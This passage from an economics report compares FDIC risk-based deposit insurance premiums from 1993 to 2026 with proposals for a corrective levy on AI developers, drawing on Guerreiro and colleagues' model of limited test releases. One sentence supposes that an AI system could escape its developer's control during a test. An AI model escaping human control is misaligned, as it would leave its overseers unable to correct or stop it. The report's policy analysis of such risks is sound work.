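Even an insurer that knew each bank's chance of failure would charge too little if it set the premium equal to its average losses. Pennacchi compares a fair premium to the extra interest a bank would pay on uninsured debt. Lenders demand more than enough to cover their average losses, because banks tend to fail in recessions, when lenders are losing money on their other investments too.

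Merton's formula accounts for this because it gives a market price. Suppose the assets of the bank with 10 percent volatility and $900 million of deposits earn two percentage points a year more than the risk-free rate. The insurer's average loss is then about $4.8 million a year, while the fair premium is $7.1 million. An insurer that charged $4.8 million would break even over the long run but would give the bank's owners a subsidy of $2.3 million a year.

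The subsidy also encourages banks to lend to borrowers whose businesses tend to fail in recessions. These borrowers pay higher interest because their defaults come at a bad time. A bank whose premium covers only average losses keeps the extra interest, while the insurer bears the risk that the losses come in a recession. Pennacchi argues that the FDIC encouraged such lending by setting premiums to reach a target for its reserves. A fair premium has the drawback of rising sharply in recessions, and Pennacchi (2002), in *Bank Deposit Insurance and Business Cycles*, designed a contract to smooth it.

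Failures that happen together also cost more than the same number of separate failures, because few healthy banks remain to buy the failed banks' assets. Suppose each of ten banks has a 1 percent chance of failing in a year, and a bank failing alone costs the insurer $50 million. The expected cost is $500,000 per bank. If all ten make the same kind of loan, so that they fail together at a cost of $150 million each, the expected cost rises to $1.5 million per bank, even though none is more likely to fail. Acharya, Santos and Yorulmazer concluded in 2010 that premiums should reflect this added cost. *Funding deposit insurance* (Oosthuizen and Zalla, 2022) summarizes their work as recommending a charge that depends on how closely a bank's returns move with those of other banks, its size and its connections to the rest of the system.

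Oosthuizen and Zalla's own paper, which the European Central Bank published, estimates how much premiums might reduce bank failures. They built a model of a banking system and fitted it to American data on household finances and bank failures. In the model, an expected 0.16 percent of banks fail each year if the government pays for failures with a fund built from risk-adjusted premiums, and 0.66 percent if it raises all the money from taxpayers after a crisis. In an industry of 4,238 institutions, that is about 7 failures a year rather than 28.

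The figures come from a model, and nobody has observed such a fall. They also do not isolate the effect of varying premiums by risk, because the comparison is with a system that has no premiums, not one with flat premiums. In the model, the government that collects premiums also insures more deposits, which helps reduce failures. The result also depends on the government collecting premiums only from banks that have survived the year's shocks. If it collected before the shocks, premiums would increase the number of failures, and the best policy in the model would be to abolish them.

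### When developers and regulators disagree about the risk

A levy on AI developers is a corrective, or Pigouvian, tax, which makes people pay for the harm they impose on others. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) argue in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that such a tax is unlikely to achieve the best outcome in AI because developers and regulators disagree about the risks.

The model has two periods and a single developer. In the first, the developer can release its system to everyone or to a limited group, whose experience may reveal how harmful the system is. In the second, it can expand the release or withdraw the system. The harm to bystanders grows with the number of users. The developer is more optimistic than the regulator about this harm, and the regulator can't tell by how much.

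If the developer and the regulator agreed about the risk, a tax equal to whatever harm occurred would lead the developer to make the right decisions. But an optimistic developer underestimates the tax it will owe. Suppose that a system would earn $1 billion and might cause $20 billion of harm. The regulator puts the chance of harm at 10 percent, so the expected harm is $2 billion and the regulator would rather keep the system off the market. The developer puts the chance at 1 percent, so it calculates an expected tax of $200 million and releases the system.

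The regulator could instead charge $2 billion at release, based on its own estimate, and the developer would then drop the system. In the model, taxes paid in advance lead to the right final decision but fail at the testing stage. An optimistic developer expects a test to end in a profitable release, so it values the test more than the regulator does and includes too many people in it. A tax on each tester could correct this, but the right rate is higher for a more optimistic developer. If the regulator asked developers for their beliefs, they would pretend to be pessimistic. A single rate for all developers would be too low for some and too high for others.

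Guerreiro and colleagues recommend that the regulator limit the number of people in the test and then use the results to decide whether to allow a general release. Every developer in their model wants a larger test than the regulator does, so they all test up to the limit, and the regulator does not need to know what they believe. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as a real example of a developer limiting a release to learn about the risks.

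This is a limited objection to a levy, partly because it applies only to taxes that charge a constant rate per user. The paper's appendix shows that a tax would do as well as the limit if it confiscated the developer's revenue unless the developer ran a test of exactly the right size, although such a tax is effectively a permit. The developer in the model also cannot spend money to make its system safer. It decides only how many people may use the system, so the model does not cover the choice that a levy is mainly meant to influence.

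The case for testing relies on a model in which harm is proportional to the number of users, so a small test is never very dangerous. That would not be true of a system that could escape its developer's control during the test.

### Developers who could not pay

A judgment-proof developer holds something very like Merton's put option. Its owners leave the public to bear any harm that exceeds the company's value, just as a failed bank's owners leave the insurer to cover deposits that exceed the bank's assets.

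Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion of harm, and could eliminate this risk by spending $200 million a year on precautions. The precautions are worth the money, since they prevent an expected $500 million of harm a year. But the owners can lose only $100 billion, so their expected loss from liability is $100 million a year, and they save money by skipping the precautions. Tougher courts and higher damages would not change this, because the owners already stand to lose everything. An annual charge of $500 million that drops to zero when the developer takes the precautions would give the owners a reason to take them, because the developer would save $500 million in charges by spending $200 million.

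Liability can still deter harms that the developer is able to pay for, but for larger harms the charge has to come before the disaster. Guerreiro and colleagues find the same when they cap the tax in their model at the developer's revenue. A tax on actual harm then leads to too many releases, even if the developer and regulator agree about the risk. A tax on expected harm still produces the right final decision, because it takes all the developer's revenue only when the expected harm is at least as large as that revenue, and such a system should stay off the market. However, the developer still runs tests that are too large, because the tax can take no more than the revenue from the test and the developer keeps the benefit of what it learns.

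Charging in advance is harder for the regulator, however, because it needs to know how likely the harm is and how much each precaution reduces it, whereas a court that awards damages needs to know what harm occurred and who caused it. If the regulator in the example could not tell whether the developer had taken the precautions, it would have to charge the same amount either way, and the developer would save $200 million by not taking them. Judgment-proof developers therefore need to be charged in advance, but the hidden information that Prescott describes in banking undermines this type of charge the most.

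A regulator could impose Marshall and Prescott's fines on high returns without observing a developer's precautions, and could collect them from a reckless developer while it was still solvent. But a developer might earn very high returns by building a better product, and the fines would discourage that too.

### Catastrophes that leave nobody to pay

A payout would be worthless after an unrecoverable catastrophe, such as human extinction or the permanent collapse of government and finance. Private insurance against such an event would be very cheap for the reason Soares gave, so a law requiring developers to buy it would add almost nothing to their costs for the worst risks, however reckless they were. A public charge could still cover those risks if the government based it on expected harm instead of expected claims. The revenue would do good only if the government spent it before the catastrophe,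 for instance on safety research or payments to the people at risk.

In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, a trial release has no value if it cannot be reversed, because the developer cannot act on what it learns. The best policy is then to permit a system if its benefits to users exceed the expected harm to everyone, and to forbid it otherwise. An advance charge equal to the regulator's estimate of the expected harm would lead to much the same decision, because a developer would release only systems that earned more than the charge. Under either policy, the regulator has to estimate the probability of a catastrophe before one has happened.

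## The FDIC's rate schedules from 1993 to 2026

The FDIC had many recent bank failures to learn from when it began charging by risk in 1993, yet its first schedule charged the riskiest banks only about a third more than the safest. Later schedules widened the gap, but nearly all banks still paid the same rate until 2007.

### The nine-cell schedule of 1993

The first schedule sorted banks into three groups by capital and three by CAMELS rating, making nine cells. The FDIC used the rating because examiners learn more about a bank than its published accounts contain. It added capital so that a weak bank could quickly lower its premium by improving a number it could see for itself. The table shows each cell's annual premium in basis points of deposits, followed by the share of its banks that failed within five years.

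| | CAMELS 1 or 2 | CAMELS 3 | CAMELS 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 23 (0.77%) | 26 (2.67%) | 29 (6.78%) |
| Adequately capitalized | 26 (2.03%) | 29 (5.51%) | 30 (14.43%) |
| Less than adequately capitalized | 29 (2.30%) | 30 (7.10%) | 31 (28.84%) |

The failure rates, which Garnett and colleagues reproduce, come from a later FDIC analysis of commercial banks between 1985 and 2000. For each quarter, the agency counted how many banks in each cell failed over the next five years. For quarters before 1993, it placed banks in the cells they would have occupied.

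Banks in the riskiest cell failed about 37 times as often as banks in the safest (28.84 ÷ 0.77), but their premium rates were only 1.35 times as high (31 ÷ 23). If each failure costs the fund 20 percent of the bank's deposits, a five-year failure rate of 0.77 percent costs about 3 basis points of deposits a year, and a rate of 28.84 percent costs about 115. On that assumption, the safest banks paid more than seven times what they cost the fund, and only banks in the two cells with the highest failure rates paid less than they cost.

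A bank with $900 million of deposits would have paid $2.07 million a year in the safest cell and $2.79 million in the riskiest. Moving from the riskiest cell to the safest would have saved the bank $720,000 a year, while reducing its expected cost to the fund by about $10 million.

The schedule also gave capital and examiners' ratings equal weight, although the ratings were more informative. Well-capitalized banks with a rating of 4 or 5 paid 29 basis points, the same as poorly capitalized banks with a rating of 1 or 2, but failed about three times as often. This mattered little because hardly any banks combined poor capital with a good rating.

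### Why the FDIC kept the rates close together

The FDIC knew that its rates understated the differences in risk between banks, and that undercharging the weakest banks would mean overcharging the safest. Garnett and colleagues describe two main reasons why it accepted this.

The FDIC needed money, and the 1991 Act that required risk-based premiums also required it to charge an average of 23 basis points until its reserve ratio reached 1.25 percent. Most banks were in the safest cell, so they had to provide most of the revenue. If that cell had held 90 percent of deposits, reducing its rate from 23 to 18 basis points would have meant charging the other banks an average of 68.

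The FDIC also worried about the banks that would have had to pay such rates. A bank with $900 million of deposits would pay more than $10 million a year at 115 basis points. If it had only $30 million of capital left, a single year's premium would take a third of it, and if that made the bank fail, the FDIC would have to pay its depositors. The agency thought charging so much would be difficult, and possibly counterproductive, for a public body that was also the only insurer. It called the narrow spread a reasonable preliminary step.

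During the rulemaking, the FDIC considered dividing the safest cell by adding a cheaper category for banks that posed minimal risk. Most of the 108 letters it received on the idea were favorable. But the commenters disagreed on how to define minimal risk, and a discount for some banks would have raised premiums for the rest. The FDIC dropped the idea, so a bank in the safest cell could not reduce its premium by becoming safer.

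### Free insurance from 1996 to 2006

The fund for commercial banks reached its 1.25 percent target in 1995. The FDIC reduced the safest banks' rate to 4 basis points from that June and to zero from January 1, 1996. The Deposit Insurance Funds Act, which became law on September 30, 1996, then barred the FDIC from charging well-capitalized, highly rated banks while the reserve ratio was at or above 1.25 percent. (Garnett and colleagues say in a note that the reduction followed the Act, but the dates they give show the reverse.) Thrifts moved to the same schedule in October 1996, after a one-time charge brought their separate fund up to its target.

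The rates, in basis points, then stayed the same for ten years:

| | CAMELS 1 or 2 | CAMELS 3 | CAMELS 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 0 | 3 | 17 |
| Adequately capitalized | 3 | 10 | 24 |
| Less than adequately capitalized | 10 | 24 | 27 |

This schedule had a spread of 27 basis points, the same as today and more than triple the first schedule's 8. But about 95 percent of banks were in the zero cell, so they all paid the same rate however far apart the other rates were. The main cause of compression was now this crowding into one category, whereas in 1993 it had been that the rates themselves were close together.

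The wider spread did not even do much to discourage those banks from becoming slightly riskier. A bank that moved from the safest cell to either neighboring cell paid 3 basis points more, the same as in 1993. For the bank with $900 million of deposits, that was $270,000 a year. Only a bank whose condition worsened badly faced a much larger increase than before.

New banks benefited most. In 1993 the FDIC assumed they posed little risk, because regulators examined their applications carefully, and it treated them as well capitalized for their first premium. After 1996 most of them went straight into the cell with a zero premium. In 2005 the FDIC's chairman, Donald Powell, told Congress that more than 1,100 new banks had insurance on $262 billion of deposits but had never paid a premium. He said older banks were "subsidizing these new and fast-growing institutions".

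The subsidy was considerable. A reserve ratio of 1.25 percent on $262 billion of insured deposits requires almost $3.3 billion, all of which had to come from other banks' earlier premiums or the fund's investment income. The assumption that new banks were safe was also wrong. Research at the FDIC found that new banks failed more often than established ones, despite starting with plenty of capital, because they earned little and were financially fragile.

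### The 2005 reform act and the four categories of 2007

In 2000 the FDIC published a paper on options for reform, and in 2001 it asked Congress for the power to charge every bank regardless of the fund's size. The Federal Deposit Insurance Reform Act of 2005, which the president signed in February 2006, removed the ban on charging the safest banks. It also gave established banks about $4.7 billion in credits toward future premiums because they had paid to rebuild the fund.

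Congress kept a weaker form of the limit on the fund's size. Once the reserve ratio passed 1.35 percent, the FDIC generally had to return half of the excess to banks as dividends, and all of any amount above 1.5 percent. Its board could suspend the dividends in some circumstances. Unlike the 1996 ban, this arrangement let the FDIC keep charging riskier banks more while it returned surplus money.

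In its final rule, the FDIC (2006) merged the nine cells into four categories, grouping cells with similar failure rates. Category I was the old zero cell renamed, and still held about 95 percent of banks. To distinguish among them, the FDIC gave the category a range of rates, from 5 to 7 basis points. A small bank's place in the range depended on its component CAMELS ratings and on financial ratios such as its share of overdue loans. The FDIC excluded the reserves a bank sets aside for bad loans, because including them would have given banks a reason to cut their reserves.

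The 2-basis-point range was still very small. The table compares the 2007 and 2008 rates with the failure rates of banks that were in each category at some point between 2007 and 2012.

| Category | Premium in 2007–2008 (basis points) | Failed within five years |
|---|---|---|
| I, safest quarter | 5 to 7 across the category | 0.51% |
| I, second quarter | | 0.83% |
| I, third quarter | | 1.99% |
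| I, riskiest quarter | | 4.57% |
| II | 10 | 4.82% |
| III | 28 | 13.09% |
| IV | 43 | 60.60% |

Banks in the riskiest quarter of Category I failed nine times as often as those in the safest quarter but paid rates at most 1.4 times as high. They failed almost as often as Category II banks, which paid 10 basis points. For the bank with $900 million of deposits, the difference between the lowest and highest rates in Category I was $180,000 a year.

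The FDIC set the formula so that, on mid-2006 data, 45 percent of the established banks in Category I would pay the minimum rate, and these banks could not lower their rate by becoming safer. The agency did this because the safer half of small banks all had a similarly low risk of a downgrade to a CAMELS rating of 3 or worse. It also kept the rates for Categories II to IV well below past losses, again because it feared that higher rates would cause weak banks to fail.

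The FDIC acknowledged in the rule that its 2-basis-point range was narrower than past losses suggested. Of the 707 comment letters it had received on the proposal, several asked it to narrow or abolish the range, arguing that the new system was untested and that banks and their supervisors had become better at managing risk. Others asked for a range of 3 basis points. Trade groups wrote on both sides. The FDIC said it had struck a balance between these requests, and agreed that the system was untested. The letters may have influenced the result, but they do not show that the industry wanted a narrow range, and banks that expected to score well would have gained from a wider one.

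Large banks had a separate formula, based on CAMELS ratings and credit ratings. FDIC staff could also move a large bank's rate up or down by half a basis point if other information contradicted the formula's result. Half a basis point on $100 billion of deposits is $5 million a year. In the third quarter of 2008, at the height of the financial crisis, staff made 16 such adjustments, 14 of them increases.

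### Wider ranges and new measures, 2009 to 2016

The crisis led the FDIC to revise the schedule in 2009. It doubled the range in Category I to 4 basis points, which it said the historical data had supported all along. It also raised rates generally to pay for the failures it expected, so banks in the category now paid from 12 to 16 basis points. The range fell from 40 percent of the lowest rate to 33 percent, but the reward for being safer doubled in dollars, which is mainly what a bank should care about when deciding whether to take a risk.

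The same revision also adjusted premiums for how much the fund would lose if a bank failed, based on who had lent the bank money. A failed bank's secured lenders are paid before the insurer, and its unsecured lenders afterward. If a bank with $900 million of insured deposits fails and its assets sell for $700 million, the FDIC loses $200 million. If the bank had replaced $300 million of those deposits with secured loans, the lenders would take the first $300 million, leaving $400 million toward $600 million of deposits. The FDIC would again lose $200 million, but it would have collected premiums on a third less in deposits. If the $300 million had instead been unsecured debt, the $700 million would have covered the $600 million of deposits and the FDIC would have lost nothing.

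The FDIC therefore raised premiums by up to half for banks with a lot of secured borrowing, and gave discounts of up to 5 basis points to banks with long-term unsecured debt. Riskier banks that relied heavily on brokered deposits, which a bank gets through intermediaries, could pay up to 10 basis points more. After these adjustments, rates ran from 7 to 77.5 basis points.

In 2011 the FDIC adopted a wider assessment base, as Congress had ordered in the Dodd-Frank Act the year before. This removed the advantage of replacing deposits with secured borrowing, so the FDIC dropped its surcharge on such borrowing. The change also shifted costs to the largest banks, which rely less on deposits. Banks with more than $10 billion of assets held 80 percent of the industry's assets, and their share of premiums rose from 70 percent to about 80 percent. Because the new base was larger, the FDIC lowered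 its rates to raise roughly the same revenue. The new rates were 5 to 9 basis points for small banks in Category I and 14, 23 and 35 basis points for the other three categories.

The FDIC stopped assigning large banks to categories and gave each one two scores: a performance score, for its ability to withstand stress, and a loss severity score, for the likely cost to the fund if it failed. A formula combined the two into a rate from 5 to 35 basis points. A good CAMELS rating no longer guaranteed a large bank a rate within a narrow band of low rates. The scores also included measures such as risky assets and rapid growth in a single type of lending, so that a bank would pay more when it took a risk instead of when the losses arrived.

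The FDIC changed the formula for small banks next, in 2016, once it had data on the hundreds of them that had failed in the crisis. The new formula applied to every established small bank and estimated the chance that it would fail within three years. One of the formula's measures, the loan mix index, multiplies each type of loan's share of a bank's assets by the rate at which banks have historically lost money on that type, then adds up the results. If losses have averaged 0.5 percent on home loans and 4 percent on construction loans, a bank with 40 percent of its assets in home loans and 20 percent in construction loans scores 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0. If the bank moves 10 percent of its assets from home loans to construction loans, its score rises to 1.35, and its premium can rise before any of the new loans has gone bad.

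Examiners' ratings still set the minimum and maximum rates. Small banks rated 1 or 2 paid 3 to 16 basis points, those rated 3 paid 6 to 30, and those rated 4 or 5 paid 16 to 30. A bank rated 1 or 2 therefore paid no more than 16, even if its financial ratios were alarming. But the range for these banks was 13 basis points, up from 4 before the change. On a $900 million base, that raised the most such a bank could save from $360,000 a year to $1.17 million.

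The table shows the initial rates for established small banks, in basis points, before any adjustments. In the 2023 schedule, the FDIC raised every rate by 2 basis points to rebuild the fund.

| Period | Best category or rating | Whole schedule | Spread within the best group | Spread of the whole schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993–1995 | 23 | 23–31 | 0 | 8 |
| June–December 1995 | 4 | 4–31 | 0 | 27 |
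| 1996–2006 | 0 | 0–27 | 0 | 27 |
| 2007–2008 | 5–7 | 5–43 | 2 | 38 |
| 2009–2011 | 12–16 | 12–45 | 4 | 33 |
| 2011–2016 | 5–9 | 5–35 | 4 | 30 |
| 2016–2022 | 3–16 | 3–30 | 13 | 27 |
| Since 2023 | 5–18 | 5–32 | 13 | 27 |
| Proposed in 2026 | 3–16 | 3–30 | 13 | 27 |

The gap between the lowest and highest rates is no wider now than in 1996, when the system hardly distinguished between banks. The improvement since then is that rates differ more within the best group, which contains most banks.

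### The June 2026 proposal

The FDIC's proposal of June 25, 2026 would lower initial rates by 1 basis point for large banks and 2 for small banks. Sullivan & Cromwell's memo *FDIC Proposes Revisions to Insured Depository Institution Resolution Planning Rule* (2026) sets out the details. Neither cut would change the spread. The proposal would also raise the asset limit for small banks from $10 billion to $30 billion. That would move 76 banks from the large-bank scorecard to the small-bank formula and save them a combined total of about $129 million a year, although some might pay more.

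The most novel part of the FDIC's 2026 proposal is a discount of up to 1 basis point for large banks that make themselves easier to wind down. A bank would earn half the discount by showing in a test that it can fill an online data room within 48 hours with the documents a buyer would need to bid for it. It would earn the other half by giving the FDIC temporary access to its data and systems. Each half would be worth $5 million a year to a bank with an assessment base of $100 billion. FDIC's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Assessments Thresholds, Rate Schedules, and Adjustments* (2026) justifies the discount by the smaller losses the agency expects when a prepared bank fails.

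The data-room test, unlike a ratio or a rating, rewards a specific precaution that the FDIC can check directly. A bank that supplied only part of the information would get no discount. If every large bank passed, the discount would no longer distinguish between them, but it would still have led them to prepare.

The FDIC expects the 2-basis-point cut for small banks to save them $917 million a year, or 7.5 percent of all premiums. It expects the cut and full discount for large banks, together also worth 2 basis points, to save them about $3.4 billion, or 27.8 percent. These figures imply that the industry pays about $12.2 billion a year on a combined base of about $21.6 trillion, an average of less than 6 basis points. Since initial rates run from 5 to 32 basis points, most of the base must be charged close to the minimum rate. The rates alone cannot show whether most banks are currently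 very safe or the FDIC's measures are missing some of their risks.

The FDIC's chairman, Travis Hill, attributed the cuts to progress in restoring the fund since its reserve ratio fell below the legal minimum of 1.35 percent in 2020, according to the ABA Banking Journal. The ratio was 1.43 percent in early 2026, the highest in at least twenty years but below the 2 percent target that the FDIC kept in its *Designated Reserve Ratio for 2026*. The Independent Community Bankers of America, a trade group for small banks, says in *FDIC Proposes Reducing DIF Assessments for Community Banks* that it had long advocated lower premiums for its members once the fund reached the legal minimum. Summers estimates that the proposal would reduce established community banks' premiums from $1.6 billion to $1.1 billion a year.

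The FDIC does not appear to have finalized the proposal by early December 2026. Comments were due by August 31. The FDIC's board approved two other measures on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *FDIC Board Approves Custodial Deposit Rulemaking and 2027 Ratio Notice* (2026), but neither was a final rule on premiums.

### Causes of compression that an AI levy could share

Even the crude risk categories of 1993 separated banks that often failed from banks that rarely did, so the compression of bank premiums came mostly from decisions about rates. An AI levy would be open to the same pressures, but its designers could avoid some of them.

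If the levy had to pay for something in particular, such as a regulator's budget or a fund for victims, its revenue target would cause compression. If four of five equal-sized developers earned the best grade and the levy had to raise $500 million, cutting the charge for those four from $100 million to $50 million each would raise the fifth's from $100 million to $300 million. Legislators could avoid this by letting the revenue vary and paying for the regulator some other way. Trout's fee and Soares's premium would both depend on expected harm, so neither needs a revenue target.

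Regulators should have less reason to fear bankrupting an AI developer than a bank. The FDIC measures risk largely by financial weakness, so its highest premiums fall on the banks least able to pay them. A developer's catastrophic risk depends on its systems and precautions, and the most dangerous developer could also be one of the richest. If the charge did bankrupt a developer, the government would have no depositors to repay. But a government might hesitate to bankrupt a company whose technology it wanted, or one whose collapse would end useful safety work, which is the problem that worried Friedman.

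A cap on the fund would do more damage in AI than in banking, because a fund for AI catastrophes might go years without paying any claims. If it collected $1 billion a year and stopped at $10 billion, it would fill up within ten years. Developers would then pay nothing, however dangerous their newest systems were, even though the absence of claims would not show that the risk had fallen. Companies that entered the industry later would never have paid, like the 1,100 new banks. Paying the proceeds to the Treasury would avoid the problem, as would returning any surplus in equal shares while continuing to charge by risk.

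AI developers would probably lobby harder than banks do, since there would be only a handful of them and each would have far more at stake in its own rate than one bank among thousands. They would all want lower rates overall, but judging by the 2006 comments, they might disagree about the spread between the lowest and highest rates, because developers that expected good grades would gain from a wider one.

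Because its system was untested, the FDIC started cautiously, with a range of 2 basis points in Category I. It widened the range as bank failures accumulated and its formulas improved. The regulator of an AI levy could start just as cautiously, but without any catastrophes to test its grades against, it might never have the evidence to justify a wider range.

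## Predictive tests: can risky firms be identified in advance?

The FDIC could test its formulas for small banks against hundreds of past failures. It had few failures of large banks to learn from, and in 2023 three large banks failed after examiners had rated them satisfactory for years.

### The backtest for small banks

The agency judges a pricing formula by its accuracy ratio, which Garnett and colleagues explain in an appendix. Analysts use the formula to rank every bank from riskiest to safest, then plot the cumulative share of failures as they move down the list. In the paper's illustration, the riskiest 30 percent of banks include 50 percent of the failures. A formula that ranked every failed bank above every survivor would score 1, and random guessing would score 0.

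The accuracy ratio can also be calculated by pairing each failed bank with each survivor. It is the share of pairs in which the formula ranked the failed bank as riskier, minus the share in which it ranked the survivor as riskier. Suppose two of ten banks fail, and the formula had ranked them riskiest and fourth riskiest. It got 14 of the 16 pairs right and 2 wrong, so its accuracy ratio is (14 − 2) ÷ 16 = 0.75.

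Before adopting its 2016 formula for small banks, the FDIC applied both the new and the old method to year-end data for 2006 through 2011. It then compared the rankings with the failures over the following three years. The last two columns convert the ratios into shares of pairs.

| Data from end of | Old method | 2016 method | Pairs right, old | Pairs right, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 67% | 85% |
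| 2007 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 78% | 89% |
| 2008 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 89% | 95% |
| 2009 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 95% | 97% |
| 2010 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 97% | 98% |
| 2011 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 97% | 98% |

The old method was weakest just before the crisis, when a higher premium might still have persuaded a bank to change its lending. It relied on examiners' ratings, capital, earnings, overdue loans and loan losses, most of which look healthy in a boom. By 2010 many of the banks about to fail were visibly in trouble, but charging them more could no longer prevent the bad loans.

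The new method's lead is partly due to hindsight. The FDIC set the formula's weights using bank data through 2011 and failures through 2014, then tested it on those same failures. It had originally estimated the old method from data for 1984 to 2005, before the crisis. The 0.35 is therefore closer to what a real forecast achieved, and the 0.70 is closer to what the FDIC might have achieved if it had known what kind of crisis was coming. Few small banks have failed since 2016, so the new formula has not yet had a demanding test on new data.

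The accuracy ratio also measures only how well a formula ranks banks by risk, so a schedule that charged the riskiest bank one basis point more than the safest could still score 1.

Even a good ranking produces many false alarms, because failure is rare. If 300 of 8,000 banks fail, and half of the failures are among the riskiest 30 percent, about 94 percent of those 2,400 high-risk banks still survive. An insurer can tolerate these false alarms because a premium is meant to reflect a chance of failure. The errors also average out over thousands of banks, though they would not average out over five AI developers.

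### A scorecard fitted to expert opinion

Too few large banks had failed for the FDIC to fit a formula to their failures, so when it designed the 2011 scorecard it used its own experts' opinions. It ranked large banks by their risk at the end of 2009, drawing mainly on an internal monitoring program. Banks that had failed or received significant government support in 2008 or 2009 got the worst ranking. Analysts then looked for financial measures from earlier years that would have predicted the ranking.

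The chosen measures did better than the existing ones at every horizon from one to four years. With data from 2006, they predicted the 2009 ranking more than twice as well as the existing ones.

This kind of test shows whether a formula matches the experts' judgments, but not whether those judgments are right. The experts also knew by then which banks had got into trouble. The FDIC partly addressed this by testing the same measures against actual failures and bailouts, and found that they generally still helped predict them. But both tests covered the same crisis, in which banks lost money mainly on bad loans and mortgage securities.

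The scorecard's weights reflect that experience. In a typical large bank's performance score, CAMELS ratings count for 30 percent, the ability to withstand losses on assets for 50 percent, and the ability to withstand a loss of funding for 20 percent. The funding part is split between the share of liabilities that comes from core deposits, which the FDIC regards as stable (12 percent of the whole score), and liquid assets (8 percent).

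A large bank that thinks the scorecard misjudges it can ask the FDIC for a different score. In May 2018 one bank objected that the scorecard treated its interest-only mortgages as higher-risk assets, according to the FDIC's *Large and Highly Complex Bank Requests for Adjustments to Total Score*. The bank argued that the borrowers were typically wealthy and had high credit scores. Such appeals can correct overcharging, but a bank that the scorecard undercharges has no reason to appeal.

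### The failures of 2023

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served venture capital investors and the companies they backed, grew from $69.9 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to $208.6 billion two years later. It put most of the new money into long-term bonds and loans. When interest rates rose in 2022, the market value of its bonds fell. According to the FDIC (2024), by the end of that year its unrealized losses on securities equaled 104 percent of its tier 1 capital, the main regulatory measure of the owners' stake.

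On March 8, 2023, SVB announced that it had sold bonds at a loss and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew $42 billion the next day and tried to withdraw another $100 billion on March 10, the day California's bank regulator closed SVB. New York's regulator closed Signature Bank on March 12, and First Republic Bank failed on May 1.

All three banks depended on deposits above the $250,000 insurance limit, and the owners of those deposits had good reason to run. The table combines figures from the Texas Bankers Association's *FDIC releases analysis of 2023 bank failures* (2026) with the banks' CAMELS ratings.

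| Bank | Uninsured share of deposits | Overall rating | Liquidity rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVB | 94% | 2 for 2019 and 2020; 3 for 2021 | 1, then 2 for 2021 |
| Signature | Nearly 75% | 2 until the day before it failed | 3 from 2019 |
| First Republic | Nearly 75% | 2 from 2018 until it failed | Raised to 1 in 2021 |

The ratings for First Republic come from RegReport's *First Republic Bank was rated 2 throughout four years leading up to* (2023). Those for SVB come from Kupiec's testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Supervisory Lessons from the SVB Failure* (2023). SVB's downgrade to 3, mainly for weak management, came only in August 2022, seven months before the bank failed.

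The public does not know what scores or premiums the scorecard gave these banks, because the FDIC keeps them confidential. But Kupiec, who once managed the economists behind the FDIC's early-warning models, thinks it highly unlikely that SVB paid anywhere near an appropriate premium. The scorecard seems to have missed each of its main weaknesses:

- Regulatory capital ignored the fall in value of bonds that SVB planned to hold until they matured. SVB had nearly $17 billion of tier 1 capital and $15.2 billion of such losses.
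- The FDIC's adjustments for unstable funding applied to brokered deposits and large time deposits. SVB relied mostly on money market accounts, which customers could empty at any time.
- SVB's government-backed bonds counted as liquid assets, although selling them meant taking a loss.
- A failure seemed unlikely to cost the insurance fund much, because uninsured depositors would normally have borne the loss.

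The CAMELS ratings would have added little warning. If the FDIC weights the six components for large banks as it does for small ones, SVB's average was only 2.25 even after the downgrade. Under those weights, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, the components most relevant to its collapse, would each have counted for 3 percent of its performance score.

Kupiec argues that anyone could have seen the danger in SVB's quarterly reports, but he was writing after the failure. He notes that many other regional banks also had large unrealized losses. A formula based on those losses alone would have flagged many banks that survived. SVB had both large unrealized losses and an extreme reliance on uninsured deposits.

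At Signature, the FDIC's experts were more worried than the bank's overall rating suggested. The monitoring program that had supplied most of the information for the 2009 ranking grades large banks from A to E, and staff can use its grades to adjust premiums. Signature had a C, meaning heightened risk, from 2017 to mid-2022 and then a D, according to the FDIC's review of the failure. An analyst at headquarters had recommended the D one quarter earlier, but the regional office disagreed. This is only weak evidence that experts can identify failures in advance, because a grade that hardly changes for five years gives little warning, and how much the C tells us also depends on how many surviving banks had one.

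Examiners had also found many problems at Signature without lowering its overall rating. The FDIC Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Signature Bank of New York* (2023) counted 49 recommendations still open when the bank failed, and concluded that the FDIC had missed several chances to downgrade the bank's management. The outside firm that conducted the review attributed part of the problem to liquidity guidance based on past experience, when depositors had withdrawn money more slowly.

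### The special assessment on uninsured deposits

The government protected all depositors of SVB and Signature, including the uninsured, to stop the panic from spreading. This added $16.7 billion to the insurance fund's losses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026). The law requires the FDIC to recover such losses through a special assessment.

The FDIC's *Special Assessment Pursuant to Systemic Risk Determination* (2023) set a charge of 3.36 basis points a quarter for eight quarters on each banking organization's uninsured deposits above $5 billion. Only 114 organizations had enough uninsured deposits to owe anything. The FDIC's *Special Assessment Collection* (2025) reduced the last payment to 2.97 basis points to avoid collecting too much. A bank with $105 billion of uninsured deposits would have paid a total of 26.49 basis points on $100 billion, or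 about $265 million.

The assessment used a measure of risk that the regular scorecard had largely left out, but only to divide the charge among banks. It was based on deposits as of December 31, 2022, more than two months before the failures, so no bank could reduce its bill by changing how it funded itself. The assessment could encourage caution only if banks expected the FDIC to use the same method after the next crisis.

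The main objection in the Bank Policy Institute's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Special Assessments Pursuant to Systemic Risk Determination* (2023) was that uninsured deposits alone are not a good enough measure of risk. The institute represents large banks that had to pay the assessment, but evidence supported its objection. Companies keep some uninsured deposits at a bank because it runs their payroll or settles their trades, and they cannot easily move them. Regulators' own liquidity rules assume that 25 percent of such deposits would leave in a crisis, compared with 100 percent of the least stable kinds of uninsured funding, but the assessment charged both at the same rate.

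The institute also disputed the FDIC's claim that larger banks had benefited most from the rescue, and said the agency had offered no analysis to support it. It asked that future assessments reflect differences in risk between banks, which would reward banks for managing interest rate risk and keeping their funding stable.

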